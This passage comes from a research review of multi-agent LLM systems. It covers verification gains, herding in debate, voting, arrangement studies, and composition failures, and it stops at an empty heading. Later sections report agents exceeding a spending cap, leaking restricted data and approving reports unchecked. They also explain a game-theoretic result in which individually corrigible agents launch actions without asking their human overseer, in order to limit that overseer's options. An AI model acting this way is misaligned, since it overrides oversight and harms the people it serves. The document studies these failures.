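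Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and a checker accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 30 per cent of the wrong answers, 82 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model and accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers, only 63 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this increase in accuracy verifier gain and measures it for 37 models on nine sets of tasks.

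Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of related models, and largest when it checked those of a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. Shared blind spots are one explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest another, that strong models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a further check by the same model finds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped most on maths and logic, where a checker can presumably test an answer without already knowing the right one.

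A different model may catch more errors because it is a better reviewer rather than because it is different. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different company's model found 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than a same-model review.

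Song also found little benefit in starting a fresh session for the review. Reviews scored 28.6 per cent in a new session and 27.1 per cent in the original conversation on F1, which combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct. The difference was not significant. This weakens the argument that a separate checker helps because it starts with an empty history, though the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete and the planted errors may differ from those that models make.

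### Groups that talk themselves into a wrong answer

Agents can also come to share a mistake through discussion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from agreement that arises because agents share a model. In a discussion, agents shift towards what the others seem to believe, and each shift makes the apparent consensus stronger.

In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. The agents disagreed at first, but by the third round all seven had accepted it. Such cases aren't rare. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and after three rounds of debate they were unanimously wrong on 469 of them (23.9 per cent). A pipeline that stops as soon as its agents agree would accept all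 469 wrong answers.

Theoretical predictions about debate are mixed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one proof that debate converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer. Another proof shows that debate among identical agents that exchange information equally brings no improvement on average. The group's belief is then a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its current value.

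In a simple model, five agents keep copying the answer of a randomly chosen colleague until all five agree. The group ends up right 60 per cent of the time if three agents start with the right answer, and 40 per cent of the time if only two do. An immediate vote would always be right in the first case and never in the second. Becker and colleagues' debates followed the same pattern, helping mainly when most agents were misled. Real agents can do better than this model if they recognise a good argument, and worse if they favour the most popular answer.

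This can happen even when agents don't talk to each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment on human taste, for 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others' choices. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in half of those groups the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list. The experiment used eight separate groups of 720 agents for each model and condition to test whether the same songs would win every time.

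In a repeat of a human experiment on song choice, some groups of language model agents could see how often each song had been chosen. In these groups, the choices of the first 30 agents usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The groups' recommendations differed from those of independent agents about nine times as much as in the human experiment when only the counts were visible, and about four times as much when the list was also sorted. Later human choices had drifted back towards the songs that people liked independently, but the agents were less able to correct themselves. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was sorted.

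The human comparison is rough because people listened to and downloaded music, while the models read lyrics. Judgments about songs also have no correct answer, so the experiment measures a loss of independence, not a rise in errors. Even so, it suggests that checkers should give their verdicts before seeing one another's. Song reports that in an earlier pilot, reviewers in a chain who could see the previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

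### Checks that bring in new evidence

A check that runs the work depends much less on what a model finds convincing. A tester who tries to move a knight from b1 to b5 can see whether the chess program refuses the illegal move. Singh and Pawar's number-matching program has the same advantage, and Lean can reject a faulty proof even if the agents that wrote it believe it is correct. But these methods check only what somebody has specified. Compiling the chess program, for example, did not test whether it followed the rules of chess.

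When no program can do the checking, agents can gather evidence again instead of rereading the draft. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how this can help even if the checker and the author run on the same model. A checker that compares several attempts at a task can see where they disagree and look up the disputed points. It can also focus on one claim at a time, and consult a source or do a calculation that the author skipped. A list of checks drawn from past failures may reveal a requirement that every attempt missed. In the Ardley pipeline, two searchers could copy the revenue separately, and the checker could open the filing wherever their figures differ. That would catch one searcher's typing error but not a blurred digit that both misread the same way.

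Agreement between different models is also useful evidence when the models rarely share mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that it can beat models specially trained to score each step of a solution. All four models were genuinely wrong together on about 2 per cent of questions, and agreement cannot reduce the error rate below that level.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and single models typically go wrong within a few hundred.

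For each move, MAKER asks several new agents, giving each one the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Each agent must return the next move and the resulting position. The agents' answers count as votes, and under a rule called first-to-ahead-by-$k$, an answer wins once it has $k$ more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$, so the vote ends if the first three agents agree. If one agent dissents, the leading answer needs four votes to win.

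Let $p$ be the chance that one agent gives the right answer, and suppose that all wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is this number raised to the power $s$. If each agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a million steps without voting would produce about a thousand errors. With $k = 2$ the system would finish without an error about 35 per cent of the time, and with $k = 3$ about 99.9 per cent of the time. The required $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

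MAKER took every vote from the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. This worked because the model's mistakes were mostly random slips, unlike the shared misconceptions that made the vote on Colombian law fail. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. MAKER also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, instead of repairing it, because such answers often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few steps were still unusually hard to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

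The method suits tasks that a developer can divide into very small steps whose answers the system can compare exactly. The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step. If an agent handles many steps at once, two correct attempts may no longer match, and voting requires exponentially more computation. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, so the experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a plan. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle directly. In an early extension to multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to divide the problem, and the results were promising.

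Voting lowers accuracy when the most likely answer is wrong. If each agent has a 40 per cent chance of being right and the others all give the same wrong answer, the right answer has only a 23 per cent chance of winning under the formula with $k = 3$. In the Ardley pipeline, voting would work well for copying a figure from a clearly printed filing. It would not help with the third run, because every copy of the analyst would follow the same instructions and put 482 in the column headed "2025".

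## Is the fault in the models or in how they are arranged?

Both are at fault, and it is hard to say in what proportion, because either a better model or a better arrangement can often fix the same failure. The developer could have prevented the shallow check in the second Ardley run by telling the checker to open the filing, but a stronger model might have opened it without being told.

Cemri and colleagues blame the arrangement more than the models. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove the faults in MAST, just as organisations full of capable people can still fail catastrophically if they are badly structured. But they also say that faults between agents call for deeper "social reasoning", the ability to work out what another agent needs to know, and they suggest training models for it.

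The rival view is that many of these failures are temporary weaknesses of the models. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair that uses the same model and tools. The pair helped most on harder tasks. It did better than the single agent on 24 tasks in ERPNext, a business software system, and 13 of those came from the templates labelled hard. The benefit was smaller with more capable models, which suggests that orchestration mainly makes up for what a model cannot yet do alone.

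### Redesigning ChatDev around the same model

Cemri and colleagues tested their view by changing ChatDev's design while keeping its model, GPT-4o. In some traces, the chief product officer agent ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the constraints. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for edge cases specific to the task.

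Their other redesign turned ChatDev's one-way process into a loop. A run ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had dealt with every review comment, or after a maximum number of rounds. Cemri and colleagues also describe this change as a high-level verification step. They made similar changes to an AG2 system for maths problems, first with a better prompt that included a verification section, and then with separate agents for solving, coding and checking.

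| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The widely quoted gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent for ChatDev are percentage points. The relative gains are 38 and 63 per cent, but they amount to 11 and 13 completed tasks out of 32, up from 8. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, and the researchers report no repeats for ChatDev, although they repeated the AG2 experiment six times. Even the best version failed 19 tasks, and the full set included programs as simple as a body mass index calculator.

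The AG2 results are more reliable and show that the benefit of an arrangement depends on the model. The three-specialist team improved on the original with GPT-4o (p = 0.03), but with GPT-4 the gain was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.4). Better prompts helped both models.

Some of the evidence for bad design could equally be explained by a weak model. For example, ChatDev's Wordle game used a fixed list of words even after the researchers asked for a game without one. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system interprets specifications, but a model working alone can also ignore a plain instruction.

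### Five arrangements on equal budgets

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test of arrangements in their study of scaling. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team (independent, centralised, peer-to-peer and hybrid) on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial.

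The table shows how often the single agent succeeded and how the success rate changed, in relative terms, with two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
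| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

An orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On the planning tasks, all four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The average change over all tasks and teams was only −0.3 per cent because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The traces suggest why the results vary so much. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the blocks and crafted it in three turns. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall, though only the third job was necessary. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

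The fixed budget also hurts teams that communicate a lot. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised team 27.7, so the single agent had roughly 670 reasoning tokens per turn and the team about 170. Developers usually let teams use more tokens. The experiment therefore shows the effect of dividing the work under a fixed token budget, and a team with a larger budget could do better.

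### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also give a rule for choosing between one agent and several. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, they conclude, adding agents tends to make things worse. The figure comes from a regression over all 260 configurations, in which the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

Here $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero at $P = 0.17$, a success rate of about 45 per cent.

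The threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487), so the crossing point could lie well to either side. The 0.236 is significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.004), but its p-value rises to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The effect of the single agent's success rate on its own remains significant after that correction, but it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, which is little help in deciding whether to add agents.

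The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 later combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and the researchers counted a gain whenever the best of the four teams beat the single agent. A low single-agent success rate also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. The single agent solved only 34.4 per cent of the command-line tasks, yet adding an orchestrator made performance worse.

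A version of the regression that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 per cent of the variation in held-out data. Adding the measures of coordination, the single agent's success rate and all their interactions raised this to 37.3 per cent. The detailed measures of how the agents work together therefore add little to the regression's overall predictive power, although the arrangement clearly matters on particular tasks.

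The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but it did badly with newer models. It predicted that the hybrid team would do best on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but the hybrid was not the best for any of them. Single agents using these models scored 45, 36 and 34 per cent respectively, while the best teams scored 48, 50 and 48. A suitable team apparently made up for most of the difference between the models, although choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates the teams' advantage.

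### What 17-fold error amplification means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. These figures are easy to misread as increases in the number of wrong answers. The researchers have a separate measure for that, the ratio of failure rates:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

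They put the ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.4 per cent for the single agent. The implied ratio for the centralised team is 1.01. Because the single agent failed more than half the time, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.87 even if a team had failed every task.

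The larger figures measure trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. A single agent scores 1.0. Hybrid teams score 5.1 and peer-to-peer teams 7.8, which places both between the centralised and independent teams. A team that scores 17.2 is therefore doing a great deal of extra work, but it can still fail only slightly more often than a single agent.

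Trace-level amplification also did not predict system performance once the regression controlled for the other measures, such as efficiency and overhead (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between arrangements.

This doesn't show that error spread is harmless. The researchers measured amplification, overhead and efficiency once per arrangement and used the same scores for all six benchmarks, so the regression has little information to separate their effects. One related term stayed significant after correction, linking higher amplification to worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.030). The spread and recovery rates in the model of how errors travel measure more directly what agents do with a mistake.

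Arrangements with some form of checking made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4 per cent fewer in financial analysis, where the checkers had structured figures to work with. Independent agents made 4.6 per cent more. But the average team was no more successful than a single agent, so the burden of coordination seems to have cancelled out the benefit of fewer errors.

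### Changing the model and keeping the arrangement

Changing the model reduced faults more than changing the framework did in the 400 runs on open-weight models that Cemri and colleagues labelled. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen2.5-Coder cut the number of faults by 63 per cent in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cut it by only 27 or 28 per cent, depending on the model. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the model, because CodeLlama is much weaker than Qwen, whereas the two frameworks do not differ as clearly in quality.

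Even the faults classified under system design in MAST vary with the model. When Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these faults fell by 39 per cent. Verification faults stayed common with both models, which fits their argument that a better model won't fix everything.

Anthropic compared models and forms of organisation at a larger scale. It told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told agents to form teams, another specified the teams (such as programming, artistic direction and play testing), and a third made one agent the chief executive. Each swarm ran for 12 hours.

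The three prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had confusing interfaces. The model greatly affected how the agents worked. With 80 agents, swarms on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Newer models merged most of theirs.

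Agents can merge more code without working together well. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of code in an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had written most of. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and fairly high code sharing. Mythos Preview belongs to Anthropic's more capable class of models, so general ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

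The experiment tests organisation less well than it tests models. Naming an agent chief executive in a prompt does not give it the power to block a merge or assign files, and all the swarms had the same forum and tools. Changing the tools can matter more, as when the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem made progress after they received a shared tree of statements. Models also differ in how readily they share facts and how they settle conflicts, so the merging results are part of a wider pattern.

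### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a prompt and a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reports were new and valid. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The swarm on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

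These totals suggest that the swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But the independent agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's discoveries were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate per token. The swarm's advantage therefore came largely from choosing where to look, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well.

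Coordination changed what the agents found. The swarm's agents built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, but they found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible would benefit from using both methods. The model again mattered a great deal, as a swarm on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, though it may not have used the same number of tokens. Bug-finding also suits a team unusually well, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work.

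### Single agents against teams in 2026

Many apparent gains from teams come from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies that compared teams with a single model. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one quick answer from the model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model answered several times and the answers were put to a vote. Teams were on average 4.2 points less accurate than baselines that used voting or a matched budget.

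One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate 74.7 per cent. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but the discussion itself lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

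A fair comparison would give the single model even more attempts, because agents in a debate have to read one another's messages. For $K$ agents that debate for $T$ rounds and read only the previous round, the cost in separate answers is

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the share of tokens in one attempt that the model writes rather than reads. If $r = 0.5$, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, so comparing the team with a vote over only five answers favors the team.

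*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* tests the 45 per cent rule on customer service tasks, using models that include GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It compares a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team's output tokens were limited based on how many the single agent used. Under this limit, the team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, trailing by 28 points on average. In the two cases where the rule predicts a gain, the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

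A single agent that scores well by luck will show a small apparent gain from adding agents, so ability and gain will seem related even if ability has no effect on the gain. To avoid this, the study measured each model's ability on separate tasks. The researchers could then no longer tell whether the gain falls as ability rises, because the range of plausible slopes ran from steeply negative to positive.

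Part of the team's loss came from a design fault. The orchestrator made its plans without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. Of the orders to change records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. The researchers built a repair but did not run it on the full set of tasks. A better team might have lost by less, so the result is stronger evidence against this team than against teams in general.

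Dividing a checklist among agents can help a little. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu from the one who studied handoffs) compared one agent that checked credit memos against six requirements with a team that divided the requirements. On three of four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with an explanation, but it also raised more false alarms. On the two Claude models, running the single agent three times and keeping everything it flagged at least once balanced catching defects and avoiding false alarms better than the team did. Those comparisons were exploratory.

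Published scores for Anthropic's models suggest the opposite. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists scores from the company's system cards for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent alone and 93.3 per cent as a team, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 88.5. Both models scored far above 45 per cent alone, but the teams still failed 44 and 27 per cent fewer questions. The stronger model gained more, which doesn't fit the idea that teams help only weak models. However, the scores are listed without token budgets, so the teams may simply have searched more.

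Good design can also make up for smaller models. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of 8-billion-parameter models matched a single 32-billion-parameter model with tools on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. The results were mixed unless the orchestrator could reason at length before it acted. Kim and colleagues found that the workers mattered more than the orchestrator. In all three model families, strong workers under a weaker orchestrator beat weaker workers under a strong one, but only by 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks.

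### Which faults a better model can cure

Whether a better model can fix a fault depends partly on whether the agent already had the information it needed. An agent that repeats a finished step, or reasons towards one action and takes another, usually has that information in its own history, so a better model could avoid these mistakes in any arrangement. But the writer in the third Ardley run lacked the information it needed. A better model in that role would probably not have helped, though a better model as the analyst might have labelled the column.

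In a related result, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that agents who all hold the same evidence can't gain information about the answer by exchanging messages. Discussion then only gives the models more computation, which they could also use by working alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, accordingly finds teams easiest to justify when the agents differ, for example in their permissions, models or expertise. Giving copies of one model different role names doesn't create such differences.

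The balance between repairs and new mistakes in the chain of ten agents also explains how a discussion that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. If an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability $a$ in each round, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability $b$, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the round lowers accuracy when the agents start above

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

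With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75 per cent. Agents that start at 60 per cent rise to 66 per cent after one round, while agents that start at 90 per cent fall to 84 per cent. This would produce something like the 45 per cent rule, but the threshold would vary from system to system.

The threshold depends on both the model and the arrangement. A checker that can open Ardley's filing raises $a$, and a model that keeps a correct answer under pressure lowers $b$. A developer who switches to a stronger model can't assume the old arrangement still helps. The new model starts from a higher accuracy, so the same discussion may now do harm unless the model is also less likely to abandon a right answer. The safest course is to compare the team with a single agent on the same budget after every model change.

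## Can agents that each behave well produce a bad result together?

Agents that each behave well can produce a bad result together, and testing them individually may not reveal the problem. Developers often test agents one at a time. Passing those tests shows that the system is reliable only if the tested property composes, meaning that a group has the property whenever every member has it.

Some properties do carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent in the Ardley pipeline ever emails the client, the pipeline never does, because it can send an email only through one of its agents. Spending limits do not carry over, since four agents that each spend less than $20 can together spend almost $80 and break a $50 budget. Consistency does not carry over either. In the third Ardley run, the analyst and the writer each used "2025" consistently but meant different twelve-month periods,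 and no test of one agent alone could have revealed the mismatch.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the behaviour of a system's components, good or bad, does not always carry over to the system as a whole. For example, the first Ardley run contained a copying error but still ended with a correct report.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes together. They call an agent aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. They add that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although faults that are tolerable in one agent may compound when many interact. A group of agents can also fail when none of them has made a mistake, because a property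 that holds for each agent may not hold for the group.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. A single such group is enough to prove this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that changing the order of the agents' roles changed the outcome dramatically, even though every agent had the same normative standards in its prompt. The paper also concludes that safety depends on the arrangement and not on the models, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which changing the model mattered more than changing the framework.

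### Five service agents and a $40 cap

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often a spending rule fails in this way. They simulated a company in which one customer opens five tickets over twelve days. The tickets go to five different agents, which handle support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent may pay the customer once, up to $20, and needs approval from a finance agent for anything larger. The employee handbook also caps payments at $40 per customer per quarter. Two payments of $20 reach that cap, and five would total $100.

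The simulation had 60 runs, six on each of ten models. In 47 of them (78 per cent), the total went over the $40 cap although every payment was within the $20 limit. In one run, three agents had already paid $15, $20 and $5, which reached the cap exactly. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and then the service recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15.

The simulation makes this failure easy. Agents find the cap only if they search the handbook, and no tool enforces it. The ledger lists individual payments without adding them up, and the messaging system blocks handoffs that mention past compensation. Looking up the ledger takes six simulated minutes, and the target for closing a ticket is six to ten minutes. Paying at least $10 to $15, depending on the issue, raises the customer's satisfaction score, and paying nothing lowers it. The customer, played by GPT-5.6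 Sol, keeps asking for money without mentioning earlier payments.

So the 78 per cent figure does not estimate how often real companies would overspend, but the comparisons within the experiment are more useful. Stronger pressure to meet targets raised violations from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30. Results also varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each broke the cap in two of six runs, while five of the other models broke it in all six.

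### Turning the case into a test

To make such cases testable, Ma and colleagues specify an operation and a property that it must preserve. In the example, the operation is repeated compensation and the property is the cap. They then check the trace $\tau$ against the company's rules and records, $K$. If $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the payments to the customer in that quarter, the check is

$$\phi(\tau, K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_1 + p_2 + \dots \le 40 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

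Ma and colleagues class a rule violation as an interaction failure only if they can identify the point where the agents or their records meet, show that it contributed to the violation, and cite the steps in the trace that link the two. If one agent invents a figure and a second repeats it word for word, with every caveat intact, they class this as one agent's failure because the handoff did not contribute to the error. It would count as an interaction failure if the second agent dropped the caveat and a decision went wrong as a result.

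They list thirteen such risks and simulated five of them. The table's middle column pools results from ten models, and the last column shows new runs on GPT-5.6 Sol after a repair.

| Rule that the agents had to preserve | Runs that broke it | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one customer stay within $40 | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| An incident report doesn't repeat a powerful manager's false explanation | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
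| An email to a customer is right about whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Restricted data doesn't reach an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who can read the company's policies | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

The incident reports went wrong because some reviewers did their own job badly, signing reports without looking at the records. That makes this case different from one where good agents produce a bad result. Across all versions of that simulation, 2 of the 438 reviewers who opened a relevant record published the false explanation, compared with 37 of the 42 who opened none.

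The leak of restricted data is closer to a failure of composition. An employee's assistant passes a harmless planning question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist is allowed to read the whole record and has instructions to answer completely, so it gives an answer that the employee has no right to see, and the assistant relays it. The specialist could have used an available channel to ask what the employee was allowed to know, but none did in 90 runs.

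For the repairs, one agent audited a trace and located the failure, another changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran the new version. To enforce the $40 cap, the repaired system adds up every agent's payments at the point where money leaves the company and blocks any payment that would take the total over the cap. Because ordinary code now enforces the rule, the result of 0 in 20 was almost guaranteed.

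The other repairs are harder to judge. Three wrong emails in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent, which includes the original 25 per cent. In the contract test, the repaired system correctly referred all 20 contracts to a person instead of signing them, but every contract was defective, so a system that never signed anything would have scored just as well. The data repair passes the employee's permissions along with the question. This seems a sound fix, but the only check that the answers were still useful was a search for a relevant keyword.

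### Two agents that would each have asked

A group of agents can lose a safety property even when its members calculate correctly and want the same outcome, as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. The overspending therefore isn't necessarily due to careless agents.

The property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or shut it down. The game uses a narrower definition, in which an agent is corrigible if it estimates that waiting for human approval is at least as good as acting immediately or switching itself off.

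The one-agent version comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose an agent thinks that an advertising campaign is equally likely to earn $3,000 or lose $1,000. Launching it is worth $1,000 on average. A manager who knows the true result and always decides correctly would approve the campaign only in the good case, so waiting for the manager's decision is worth $1,500. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to ask before launching. That reason weakens if the manager makes mistakes. If the manager decides wrongly 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only $900, and the agent would do better to launch.

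Agrawal and colleagues represent the agent's belief about the value of its action as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The human approves an action worth $u$ with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta} + 1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. The agent is corrigible exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent therefore has the most reason to wait when it is uncertain and its overseer is reliable. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects more than 0.5 from its action goes ahead without asking, and one that expects less than −0.5 switches itself off without asking.

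In the two-agent example, a firm has two possible campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, the firm receives that campaign's profit, $u_1$ or $u_2$. If both run, they split the budget 40 to 60 and the firm receives $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Both agents want the firm to do well, but each is optimistic about its own campaign, expecting a mean profit of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, expecting −0.48. The table shows both agents' estimates of the firm's profit for each combination of choices, with the first agent's estimate listed first.

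| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent has scrapped its campaign, each agent prefers waiting to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48, so each is corrigible alone. But if both intend to wait, the first agent can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it launches, the second agent also does better by launching, with 0.10 instead of 0.03.

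At that point neither agent can gain by changing its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only pure equilibrium (meaning one in which neither agent chooses at random). Both campaigns go ahead without anyone asking the manager. By its own estimate, each agent is worse off than if both had waited. The first gets −0.10 instead of 0.39, and the second gets 0.10 instead of 0.40.

The agents launch to limit the manager's options. If the first agent waits, the manager could run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching rules this out, and the second agent reasons the same way.

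### When waiting composes

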